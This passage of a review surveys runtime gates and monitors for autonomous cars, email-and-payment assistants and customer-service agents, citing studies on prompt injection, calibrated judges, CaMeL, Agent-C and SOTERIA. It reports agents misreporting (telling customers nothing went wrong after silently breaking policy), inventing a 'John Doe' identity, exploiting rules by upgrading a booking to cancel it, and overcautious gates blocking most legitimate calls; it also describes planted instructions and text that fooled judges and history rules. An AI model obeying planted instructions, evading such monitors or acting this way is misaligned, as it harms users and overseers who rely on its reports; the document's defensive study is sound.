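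*Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (Shu, Hong and Guo, 2026), a November competition entry, shows how much shared perception can matter. It started with a camera-only planner and tested it on five-second scenes reconstructed from real drives. A scene scored zero if the car left the road or caused a collision. Otherwise, the score was the car's progress relative to the human driver's.

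The first additions to the planner were simple checks on its outputs. These kept a stationary car waiting until the vehicle ahead moved, stopped a moving car behind obstacles, and replaced any path that left the road shown on the planner's map. The full system also has a second path generator trained to keep away from road edges, and finer rules for starting and stopping.

| | Planner alone | With simple checks | Full system |
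|---|---|---|---|
| Validation: scenes with a crash or road exit, of 3,625 | 103 | 90 | 45 |
| Validation: at-fault collisions | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Validation: mean score | 0.936 | 0.924 | 0.957 |
| Hidden test: mean score | 0.9205 | 0.9711 | 0.9763 |
| Hidden test: km per incident | 0.83 | 1.96 | 2.28 |

The simple checks did little on the validation scenes because in most failures the car left the road by a few decimetres, at places where the planner's map wrongly showed road. A check against the same map could repair only a minority of these failures. Most of the later improvement came from the second path generator, which had learned from accurate maps during training. This training is a soft constraint, and here it prevented more incidents than the rules did. The simple checks worked much better on the hidden test scenes, so their value depends on the mix of scenes. There were too few collisions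 to show whether the checks prevented any.

On the validation scenes, the simple checks lowered the mean score because cars waited when a human driver would have gone. Some waiting cars were also hit from behind, although the simulated traffic replayed recorded movements and a real driver might have braked. Letting the car creep forward when the road ahead was clear halved the number of these collisions. The map that the rules use doesn't include cyclists, so no rule based on it can protect them.

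Many published results come from tests that leave out the perception problem. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) notes that on nuPlan, a widely used driving benchmark, the strongest planners with rule-based components receive the true positions of everything around them. Their scores measure how good the rules are when the inputs are right.

The best evidence from real roads covers whole systems. Waymo (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over more than 220 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. This is the company's own analysis, but the difference is very large. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement is due to the validation layer, because Waymo doesn't run a fleet without one. The mileage is also far short of 30 billion, but it is enough to compare serious crashes with those of human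 drivers, which is probably what most passengers want to know.

### Too cautious, or too trusting

Critics object that worst-case rules make cars drive too cautiously. *The Safety Shell* (2023) tested several safety architectures and found that the RSS version could not keep driving normally whenever an object stayed in front of the car, and that its interventions needed braking at 8 m/s², close to an emergency stop. *ScenePilot* (2026) calls the RSS distances intentionally conservative and notes that steering can sometimes avoid a collision that braking alone cannot.

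The reduction in traffic flow follows from the formula. The table is for a steady stream of five-metre cars travelling at 30 m/s, each exactly at its minimum gap, with the same response time and acceleration as before.

| Own braking, at least | Lead car's braking, at most | Minimum gap | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 42 m | 2,307 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 83 m | 1,225 |
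| 4 m/s² | No limit | 139 m | 748 |
| 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 207 m | 509 |

The rule of staying two seconds behind gives a gap of 60 metres and 1,662 cars an hour. RSS can therefore allow more traffic than that rule or far less, depending mostly on how much braking the car can guarantee. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later paper from Mobileye, argues that RSS need not slow traffic, and the first row supports this for cars with good brakes on a good road. The paper also estimates that a version of RSS for human-driven cars would eliminate roughly 99% of front-to-rear crashes. This estimate comes from the developer and assumes that the sensors work about as well as existing ones.

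The other objection is that the rules rely too much on other drivers. The proof fails if the lead car brakes harder than B, perhaps because it hits a fallen boulder, or if another car cuts in too close for braking to help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that every driver has to assume something. With no limit on B, a car has to treat the moving car ahead as if it were stopped, as in the third row of the table. They want regulators to set the values, so that everyone knows which assumptions a car may make.

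Driving without assumptions is impossible, as the reply says. But if a regulator sets B at 8 m/s² and a sports car brakes at 10, the regulator has settled who is to blame, and the crash can still happen. In practice, the formula leaves some margin because it assumes that several bad things happen together. If the lead car in the first example brakes at 10 m/s², a follower that was accelerating hits it at about 9.5 m/s, while one that was holding a steady speed stops 66 centimetres short.

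## An email and payments assistant behind a gate

An assistant that handles someone's email and payments acts through a few tools, such as one that sends a message and one that transfers money. Blocking one of these actions is usually safe, so the difficulty is telling which ones break a rule. Ray works with three rules:

- Privacy: the assistant never emails personal data to anyone outside an approved list.
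- Daily cap: its transfers to any one recipient never add up to more than a fixed amount in a day.
- Revocation: it sends nothing after the user revokes its access.

Even an obedient model needs such rules, because it reads text written by strangers. An email may contain an instruction to forward an invoice to some address, and the model may follow it as if it came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

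Software can check the cap and the revocation rule against recorded facts, but the privacy rule needs a judge to decide whether a text contains personal data.

### Security monitors before language models

The theory of such gates is older than language models. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule, and proved that they can enforce only safety properties. One such property is that a program never sends messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it refuses every send in the second.

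The file rule is a crude way to stop a program from leaking what it reads. A more exact rule would forbid messages that reveal anything about the file, but no such monitor can enforce exactly that, because the rule depends on more than a single run. Suppose an assistant tells a stranger that its user is busy on Tuesday. This reveals something about the calendar only if a different calendar would have led to a different answer, and the monitor can't observe what would have happened. It has to enforce something stricter, such as the file rule, which also stops harmless messages.

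In *Edit Automata* (2003; journal version 2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker gave monitors more power. An edit automaton can hold actions back and insert new ones. In their example, customers must pay for the apples they take from a market, so the automaton holds back the taking until the payment arrives and then releases both. Used this way, an edit automaton can enforce any rule about finite sequences that a computer can check, because it can hold actions back until the sequence so far complies.

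They also proved that the advantage disappears if the monitor must pass on each compliant action before it sees the next one. The monitor can then enforce only safety properties on a program that may attempt any sequence of actions. A monitor for an AI assistant is usually in this position, because the assistant needs the result of a search before it can write a reply and the outcome of a payment before it can report it to the user.

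### Which rules a gate can enforce exactly

Ray's result that a gate can enforce only safety properties exactly is one half of a theorem. The theorem assumes that the gate gets a correct yes-or-no answer about every fact the rule mentions. Such a gate can be both sound and transparent if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise its permitted histories, meaning the records of past actions that have not yet broken the rule. (The rule also has to permit at least one course of action.)

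Ray proves the "if" part by building the gate. The gate records the actions that have taken effect and checks whether the record would still be permitted with the proposed action added. If not, it blocks the action. The gate is sound because every violation of a safety property happens at a definite step, and the gate blocks that step. A compliant sequence contains no such step, so the gate never interferes with it.

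The "only if" part is a proof by contradiction. Suppose a gate is sound and transparent for a rule that isn't a safety property. Then some endless sequence of actions breaks the rule, although every finite beginning of it could have continued in a compliant way. If the gate receives this sequence one action at a time, the actions up to each step could be the start of a compliant sequence, which a transparent gate must let through. The gate therefore allows every action, and so the whole forbidden sequence, which contradicts its soundness. The gate must also be able to recognise permitted histories, because a history is permitted exactly when the gate would allow every action in it.

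The earlier rule that every payment eventually gets a confirmation fails in this way, because a payment followed by unrelated emails forever is such a sequence. An edit automaton couldn't help by holding the payment back, since a bank confirms a payment only after receiving it. Ray also shows that letting a gate replace actions as well as block them doesn't allow it to enforce any additional rules, and that a gate that chooses at random can still enforce only safety properties.

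The daily cap is a safety property, and the gate needs only simple sums to enforce it. For each recipient k and day w, it stores the total already sent, S(k, w), and allows a transfer of v only if

S(k, w) + v ≤ c

where c is the cap. If the cap is €500 and the assistant has already sent €300, the gate blocks a transfer of €250 and would then allow one of €200. The blocked transfer doesn't count because no money moved. The day has to come from a trusted clock, since an assistant that could choose the date could avoid the cap.

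The guarantee is exact, but it covers only the limit written in the rule. The assistant could still send €500 just before midnight and another €500 just after, or pay €500 each to a hundred different recipients. A second cap on the total paid to all recipients would limit the hundred payments and is just as easy to enforce.

### Checking whether a rule ever applies

Companies may write dozens of such rules, and a badly written one may never block anything. Checking for this in advance would be useful, but Ray proves that if the rule language is rich enough, no program can determine for every set of rules whether it can ever forbid an action. A language with two counters is rich enough if rules can raise them, lower them and test whether they are zero. Rules using these counters can simulate any computer program, so a checker that always worked could also determine whether any given program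 will eventually stop, which is impossible. A gate can still enforce these rules one action at a time.

The check becomes possible if counters only go up, rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and the rules for one recipient never refer to another. A total that has passed €500 can't come back down, so the checker can treat all larger totals alike. The checker also needs to consider only one recipient, because if the rule can block a transfer at all, it can do so in a history with a single recipient. The problem is then in PSPACE, so the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the length of the rules, although the running time may be very long.

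The cap and the revocation rule fall within this fragment, as do rate limits and rules that require a login before access. A cap on payments minus refunds doesn't, because refunds lower the total. A company that wants to check its rules might do better to cap payments and refunds separately.

### How a judge's misses add up

When the gate relies on a judge instead of true facts, the theorem guarantees only that no email the judge flags gets out. The judge gives each action a risk score, and the gate blocks actions that score at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of harmful actions let through but blocks more harmless ones. For each rate of missed harmful actions, the information available to the judge determines the lowest possible rate of false blocks. Reducing that rate further requires more information, such as who asked for the action.

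Small miss rates add up over a long task. If a share q of steps propose a violation, the judge misses a share β of those, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in H steps is

1 − (1 − qβ)^H

Suppose the assistant proposes a violation in 5% of its steps and the judge misses 1% of them. Each step then has a 0.05% chance of letting a violation through. The chance of at least one getting through is about 5% over 100 steps, about 39% over 1,000 steps, and more than 99% over 10,000 steps. To keep that chance near 5% over 1,000 steps, the judge could miss no more than about one violation in a thousand.

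Real mistakes are rarely independent, since a judge that misses one kind of leak will probably miss it again. The 39% would be lower in that case, because the misses would be concentrated in fewer tasks. However the mistakes are correlated, the chance of at least one miss over 1,000 steps can't exceed 50%, because the expected number of misses is 0.5. But an attacker who finds something the judge misses can use it repeatedly, which raises both q and β.

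### Calibration certificates

Developers can choose the threshold so that it comes with a statistical guarantee. Ray uses a form of conformal prediction, the method that set the margins of the adaptive robot shield. The developer collects n known violations, has the judge score them, and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where

k = (n + 1) × target miss rate, rounded down

With 19 known violations and a target of 5%, k is 1, so the gate blocks every action that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring known violation. A new violation is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it scores below the other 19, and gets through, at most one time in 20.

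With 18 violations or fewer, k is zero, and the gate can meet the 5% miss target only by blocking every action. This happened with all 23 judges that Ray tested on material from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted attacks. The material contained only 35 violations, and Ray used half for calibration and half for testing, which left too few calibration examples for even a perfect judge to avoid blocking everything.

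Even at targets that 35 examples could support, the gate could block many harmless actions. At a 10% target, a judge based on the open-weight model Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless actions. The judges received only a short instruction, without its context. On a curated set of 60 actions, a different judge with the same target missed 6.4% of violations and blocked only 3% of harmless actions, so the results depend heavily on how easy it is to tell violations from harmless actions.

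Longer tasks need far more examples. To certify a 5% limit over 1,000 steps, the basic method divides the limit by the number of steps, which leaves 0.005% per step and requires at least 19,999 known violations. If the developer somehow knew that only 5% of steps would propose a violation, 999 known violations would be enough. Calibrating on whole recorded tasks avoids the division, and 19 tasks can be enough, but they have to be representative of future tasks from beginning to end.

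The certificate also depends on exchangeability, which means that the violations used for calibration could be swapped with those that later reach the gate without changing the statistics. This is a reasonable assumption if both come from the same users doing the same kinds of work, but a new tool or a new kind of fraud can break it. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a developer with an unlucky set may get a threshold that misses more than 5% of violations. Deliberate attacks are another problem. Ray found that changing the text a judge reads, but not the action, made most of the judges tested miss more violations. The cap and the revocation rule keep their guarantees in all these cases because they don't use a judge.

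### Blocking changes what the assistant does next

Ray also ran a complete assistant on AgentDojo, with a gate between the model and its tools. The assistant, a small open-weight model with seven billion parameters (7B), did 949 tasks under each condition, and the material it read contained planted instructions.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
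| 7B judge, high threshold | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3B judge, lower threshold | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate prevented most attacks, partly because it blocked most of the assistant's calls. Blocking 78% of calls at random would reduce single-call attacks to about 1% if the assistant never retried. The judge was somewhat selective, though, since attacks fell by about nine-tenths while completed tasks fell by less than a third. In the office tasks, the strict gate brought no security benefit because no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet it blocked 85% of calls and lowered task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter gate's effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance.

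These models are weak by late-2026 standards, and a better judge would need to block less. A gate can cause some attacks to succeed while preventing others, and this probably holds for stronger systems too. In a paired rerun of 389 cases, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22.

When the gate blocks a call, the assistant gets no result and proposes something else, which may be harmless or may be another step towards what the attacker wants. Logs recorded without a gate contain no such second attempts, and Ray proves that developers can't use them to work out how much blocking is needed. The proof uses two imaginary assistants with identical logs and judge scores. After a block, one stops safely while the other proposes a new violation. Developers can tell the two apart only by testing with the gate switched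 on.

A gate can do better if it keeps a record of what it has blocked. Ray calculates this for a small model with one retry. The judge gives 40% of first proposals a high score, and 80% of those are violations. The rest get a low score, and 20% of those are violations. If the gate blocks a proposal, the assistant makes another, which always gets the same score. The second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked one scored high, but only 2% of the time if it scored low.

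The best gate therefore blocks the retry in the first case and allows it in the second. With the chance of a violation limited to 5%, it blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per task. A gate that uses only the current score and the attempt number blocks 0.86, and a fixed threshold blocks 1.14. Much as a shield for a game requires a model of the game, the calculation requires a model of how the assistant reacts to a block, which nobody has for a real assistant.

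### Tracking where data came from

The source of an instruction often matters more than its wording. Ray tested whether judge models detect this difference, using 123 pairs of cases with identical actions and instructions. In one case the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from text returned by a tool. A 7B judge gave the unauthorised case the higher risk score in 116 pairs. A 3B judge did so in 15 and gave equal scores in the other 108. But software can record where each piece of data came from, which lets the gate check the source without a judge.

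*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a banking example with two runs, in which the assistant reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions, while in the other it goes to an account mentioned only in an email. The final call looks the same in both, so the rule has to refer to the history. It flags a transfer if the recipient never appeared in earlier account data.

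They replayed recorded runs of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and compared this history rule with a simpler one that flags every transfer without a recorded approval. The history rule caught 70.0% of successful attacks, compared with 79.2% for the simpler rule, and flagged 24.0% of honest runs, compared with 44.0%. The GPT-4o set had only 25 honest runs, but across 700 honest runs from many models, the history rule cleared 75 that the simpler rule had flagged. Flagging a quarter of honest runs is still a lot for a bank customer, and any rule of this kind will flag a first payment to a new supplier.

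Attackers can also write into the history. The first version of the rule trusted any text formatted like an account record, and planted text could defeat it in 94% of the banking runs it would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to accept a recipient only if it came from a lookup the assistant had made itself. This change stopped all the planted text they tried without affecting the detection rate or the rate of false alarms. It wouldn't help if an attacker controlled the account service.

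CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, builds source tracking into the whole assistant. One model reads the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls, but it sees no untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads emails and web pages and extracts values such as a date or an amount, but it can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program. As *ToolFence* (2026) describes, the interpreter labels every value with its origin and permitted uses and passes the labels on through later steps. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy.

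The privacy rule can then become a rule about labels, for example that nothing labeled as derived from the user's medical folder may go to anyone outside the approved list. The system records whether an email body has that label, so Ray's theorem applies again and the gate can enforce the rule exactly. But the rule now restricts text by where it came from, so it blocks a harmless sentence from the medical folder and allows personal data that the user typed into the request, unless that data is labeled too. A malicious email can also still make the quarantined model extract the wrong amount, so the policy has to specify which values from an email the assistant may use in a payment.

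A cruder design takes tools away. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies assistants that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. An assistant that sends its user's free times to anyone who asks for a meeting reveals private data, but the user wants it to. Dongol therefore counts a disclosure as a leak only if the same assistant could not have made it with a model that never obeyed planted instructions. This avoids the problem Schneider identified, because a person compares possible runs in a proof before the assistant is in use.

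Dongol's main theorem is that such an assistant is secure if the gate revokes all the tools that a planted instruction could use, no later than the first untrusted read, and never restores them. A computer has checked the proof. The theorem assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single call and that secrets don't affect when the model obeys. It covers only leaks, so a planted instruction could still make the assistant do something harmful without revealing anything. The revocation rule resembles Schneider's rule against sending after reading a file and has the same drawback, since an assistant that can't send email after reading email can't reply to any.

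Asking the user to approve each message lets the assistant reply again, but the user has to approve the exact text. If the user approves only the use of the email tool, a planted instruction can cause the assistant to use up the approval on a different message, and the gate then blocks the reply the user wanted.

### What source tracking costs

CaMeL requires the model to write much more text, because a program is longer than a single tool call. In a test on 17 desktop-computer tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured 456,105 output tokens with CaMeL and 13,120 without a defence. Input rose by only about two-thirds. CaMeL's planning cost $5.40 for all 17 tasks, which is affordable for many uses.

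The loss of completed tasks is more serious. In *AutoDojo* (2026), with no attack under way, the older Google model Gemini-2.5-Flash completed 63.2% of AgentDojo tasks without a defence and 28.1% with CaMeL. One set of attacks succeeded 50.4% of the time without a defence and 0.3% with CaMeL. Under those attacks, the model completed 40.1% of its tasks without a defence and 30.8% with CaMeL, a much smaller loss. Results also depend heavily on the model, and four others completed between 26.3% and 59.6% of tasks with CaMeL.

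Some of this loss comes from asking a weak model to write a correct program before it has seen the material, and better models should reduce that part. Some loss will remain because some requests can't be fully planned in advance. For example, if a user asks the assistant to do whatever the landlord's latest email requires, the plan depends on text that the planning model isn't allowed to read.

Softer defences interfere less with the assistant's tasks but also give less protection. One that comes with AgentDojo repeats the user's request to the model. *CapLite* (2026) tested it on eight small models, and 13% of 7,432 attacks still succeeded. That rate may be tolerable for an assistant that only drafts replies for its user to send. For one that can move money, a daily cap on transfers limits the loss from a successful attack without affecting tasks that stay below the cap.

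## Customer-service agents that must follow company policy

A strict gate kept the email assistant in the previous section from completing many of its tasks. Companies face the same problem with customer-service agents. Rebooking a flight, for example, may take a dozen steps, most of them subject to a policy rule. Four studies published since December 2025 measured the effect of enforcement, with conflicting results. In one, agents almost never completed a task within the rules, even with a checker that rejected most violations. In the other three, enforcement usually raised the number of tasks completed.

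### Simulated airlines and shops

Most of the test cases come from one family of benchmarks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline and an online shop. The agent gets a policy document and tools that read or change a database, while a second language model plays the customer. Each of the 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks has a single correct outcome. The agent succeeds if the final database matches that outcome and the customer has received any information the task calls for. Sometimes the agent has to refuse a request, such as one to change the flights on a basic economy ticket.

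GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. It was also inconsistent, with only about a 25% chance of completing the same retail task eight times in a row.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get full marks under this scoring even if it breaks the policy, for example by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it. Anyone studying enforcement therefore needs a separate measure of whether the agent followed the rules.

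*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose customers have their own tools, such as a switch for airplane mode. Success fell by about 20 percentage points when agents had to talk a customer through a repair instead of controlling everything themselves. A gate on the agent's tool calls can't stop a customer from pressing the wrong button. The enforcement studies used only the airline and retail tasks.

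### A policy rule as a formula

The airline's policy forbids cancelling a reservation if the passenger has already flown part of it. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write the rule as a formula over tool calls:

∀c: Cancel. ∃d: NoFlown. d ≺ c ∧ d.reservation = c.reservation ∧ d.result = true

Before each call that cancels a reservation, the agent must have called a checking tool that confirmed no flight on that reservation had been flown. This is a safety property, so a gate can enforce it by keeping a record of past calls.

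The airline cares whether a reservation has been flown, but the formula also requires the agent to check this before cancelling. An agent that cancels an unflown reservation without checking violates the formula but harms nobody. Violation counts in these studies include such cases.

### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, March 2026) reported the discouraging result from 2,970 episodes of τ-bench with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the plain set-up, the model calls tools directly. In the others, the same model serves as a planner, an actor that proposes each call, and a verifier that approves or rejects it. After a rejection, the actor gets the verifier's criticism and can try again. One version of the verifier also has the policy rules in its prompt.

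For a safe success, the agent had to leave the database in the correct final state without breaking any of three kinds of rule. These required it to verify the customer's identity, get explicit confirmation before irreversible changes, and not make up identifiers such as customer numbers.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed, verifier with policy | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier with policy |
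|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. Set-ups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, an overhead that Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax. They conclude that the models could recognise violations but could rarely find a compliant alternative after the verifier blocked an action.

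This was not a test of a hard constraint, because the verifier was a language model and the software carried out the action anyway after a third rejection in a row. The override made little difference, as it affected only 28 episodes, but using a language model as the verifier probably mattered a great deal. In 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes, the model used a made-up identifier. In one case, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted it. The verifier was unlikely to stop such lookups because its instructions told it to approve every call that searches for a customer.

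The recovery figures also make the models look worse at recovering than they are. After a block or a tool error, the models completed between almost none and 21% of tasks. But with a verifier running, they completed only 21.3% of tasks even when nothing went wrong, and 18.7% when the verifier had rejected something and no tool error occurred. GPT-OSS-20B's zero recovery rate after safety rejections in retail is based on three cases.

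The table shows that safe success was already almost zero without the verifier, so the verifier didn't destroy it. The extra overhead is better established, although part of it comes from the planner, which runs on every turn whether or not the verifier blocks anything. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, calls the verifier tax the most consequential finding in the field, but notes that it rests on a single study and needs independent replication.

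### Simple gates that raise success

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, July 2026) tested a much simpler check, which had the opposite effect. The check consists of gates, which are short pieces of ordinary code. Each gate reads the proposed call and the database, then either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. One gate blocks cancellations that the policy forbids. The others check baggage changes, passenger numbers, and whether the agent has read a record before changing it.

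On the airline tasks, four gates raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap model, from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The chance of completing a task five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%. For the much stronger GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that test.

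The gates helped because the airline's tools are permissive. The cancellation tool carries out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. If the agent forgets a rule, the tool cancels the reservation without showing an error, and the agent may tell the customer that nothing went wrong. Reddy, Challaram and Basu found that 78% of the failures they observed were silent in this way. When a customer asks for something forbidden, the database should often end up unchanged, so blocking the call can make the task succeed. In the email tests, however, the strict gate also blocked many calls that the user's task needed.

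In one airline task, the customer lies to get a cancellation the policy doesn't allow. The gate checks the booking record, so the lie doesn't affect its result. Agents with gates handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16.

The gates didn't help with the retail tools, which already reject many forbidden requests. Success went from 62.5% to 57.8%, which could be due to chance. A company that controls its own tools can build the rule into the tool.

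Ordinary code always gives the same answer to the same input, but that answer can be wrong. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, and that gate accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 blocks were correct. The gates also let a call through if their own code crashes, so a bug can remove the protection as well as cause false blocks. The gains may be somewhat smaller on new tasks, because the team wrote and tested the gates using the same tasks.

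### Checking calls while the model writes them

When these gates reject a call, they leave the agent to work out what to do next. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) introduces Agent-C, which instead makes the model write a different call. Developers specify rules about the sequence of calls in a small language with operators such as Before and After. Under one retail rule, the agent can read an order's details only after it has looked up the order's owner by email address.

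When the model has written a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the record of past calls and translates both the record and the rules into logic. Z3, an automatic solver, then checks whether

record ∧ rules

is satisfiable, meaning that at least one continuation of the record would satisfy every rule. If so, the call goes ahead. If not, the software rewinds the model's text to the start of the call and samples again. This is close to what a grammar mask does for JSON, with a compliant sequence of calls in place of a valid string. If the retries run out, the agent gets an error message and the forbidden call never runs. Commercial models don't expose the probabilities of all their tokens, so for those Agent-C has to prompt the model again.

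When a rule requires a future action, the solver checks only that the agent can still comply. For example, if the agent must close every file it opens, the solver will let it open a file because it could close the file later, but the agent may never do so. If the agent stops before closing the file, Agent-C can only record that the session ended in error.

With Agent-C, conformance was 100% in every test. The share of retail tasks that agents completed within the rules rose from 11.3% to 42.1% for the small model Qwen3-8B and from 76.5% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the customer tries to get something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account. Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 29.4% of these tasks without Agent-C, and no model took it in any of them with Agent-C.

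Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds per task with Agent-C and 333 without it. Rewinding worked better than prompting again. On retail tasks, it raised Qwen3-8B's compliant completions from 36.5% to 42.1% and used 40% fewer output tokens.

On the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B completed more tasks within the rules with AgentSpec, an earlier monitor that checks calls against simpler rules, than with Agent-C (38.7% versus 35.8%). But with AgentSpec, the agent broke a rule in about a fifth of all tasks.

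### SOTERIA: a plan proved before the first call

SOTERIA, published in November, adds a plan that software checks before the agent acts. Set-up happens once for each company. A language model reads the policy and the tool descriptions and drafts the formulas, along with a contract for each tool stating what it needs and returns. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the drafts and add missing rules. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 24 formulas for the airline and 33 for the shop.

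When a request comes in, the model writes a plan in a small formal language. The plan is a flowchart whose steps are tool calls and whose branches depend on the results. A plan for a cancellation might look up the reservation, calculate the hours since booking, cancel if 24 or fewer have passed, and otherwise refuse. For standard procedures, the model can also use ready-made sub-plans that the software has already checked.

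SOTERIA then turns the plan into proof obligations for Dafny, an automatic program verifier. Dafny has to prove three things:

- Every call meets the tool's contract.
- The plan can't get stuck. If K is everything known at a step and g₁ to gₙ are the conditions on its branches, then K must imply g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ. A plan with branches for "under 24 hours" and "over 24 hours" fails, because a booking exactly 24 hours old has nowhere to go.
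- Every path through the plan satisfies every formula.

The cancellation plan above fails the last of these because it never checks whether the passenger has flown. Dafny's error goes back to the model, which can revise the plan up to eight times. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed within that limit, compared with 38 of 60 without them. If none passes, SOTERIA continues with the best partly verified plan.

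The agent doesn't have to follow the plan, so a monitor checks every call against the formulas before the call runs. If the agent tries to cancel too early, the monitor blocks the call and returns a message that the flown check must come first. The agent also sees a list of the plan's remaining steps, which shrinks as results arrive. It can still do harmless things outside the plan, such as looking up a second reservation if the customer asks. A stricter mode permits only the planned steps.

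He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks: 50 airline, 114 retail, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and computing jobs. SOTERIA's conformance was 100% throughout, while no baseline exceeded 93%. For each model and benchmark, its success rate, which counts only tasks completed without a violation, was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best baseline's. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

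| Model and tasks | No guard: completed | No guard: completed without a violation | SOTERIA: completed (all without a violation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 48.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 27.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Toolathlon | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Opus 4.6, retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

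The monitor is a hard check that guarantees the agent complies with policy. With verified plans but no monitor, Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of the airline tasks, but only 38% without a violation. With the monitor on, it still completed 62% and committed no violations.

In retail, most of Opus's improvement seems to come from the plan. Without a guard, Opus often collected all the facts it needed and then handed the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. When a task required a change, Opus made it only 57% of the time. The plan told it which change to make and when. More reasoning might have had a similar effect, because the tests ran every model at low reasoning effort. In the Agent-C tests, the older Sonnet 4.5 completed 76.5% of a similar set of retail tasks within the rules and without a guard, so Opus's 46.5% looks like an unusually weak baseline.

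The smaller gains are also less certain than they look in the table, because each figure comes from a single run. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three revisions per plan instead of eight. SOTERIA averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The difference in conformance was much clearer, with SOTERIA at 100% and AgentSpec at 91.2%.

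### What full conformance leaves out

He and colleagues measure conformance using the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so a score of 100% shows that the monitor works but not that the agent followed the airline's policy.

Some rules can't be stated in terms of tool calls. The shop's policy requires the customer to confirm a return before the agent processes it, but a customer's "yes" is a message, not a tool call, and none of SOTERIA's formulas mentions confirmation. Kamath and colleagues add a tool called action_confirmed, which the agent calls to record that the customer has agreed. The gate can then require that call, but the model still decides whether the customer said yes. If the customer pressed a button to confirm, the gate could check that directly without relying on the model's judgment.

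Identity checks have the same problem. In both systems, the login formulas require either a successful lookup or just an earlier one, and neither checks where the email address came from. An agent that invents an identity, as GPT-OSS-20B did with John Doe, could satisfy them if the lookup succeeded. Sah and colleagues count invented identities as violations, which may partly explain why their results differ from the others. They propose a gate that rejects any identifier that hasn't already appeared in the session, which ordinary code could enforce.

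People can also approve a formula that is wrong. While auditing their results, He and colleagues corrected rules they had encoded incorrectly and added others they had missed. The published list still seems to have gaps. The policy allows compensation of $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. As printed, the formulas require the flight to be cancelled or delayed and the amount to be one of these two, but they don't require the amount to match the event. An agent could pay a family of three $300 for a delay that entitles them to $150, and the monitor would count it as compliant.

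In another example, an unguarded agent in an airline task upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. But their 24 formulas allow both cabin upgrades and the cancellation of business-class reservations, and none forbids upgrading a reservation in order to cancel it.

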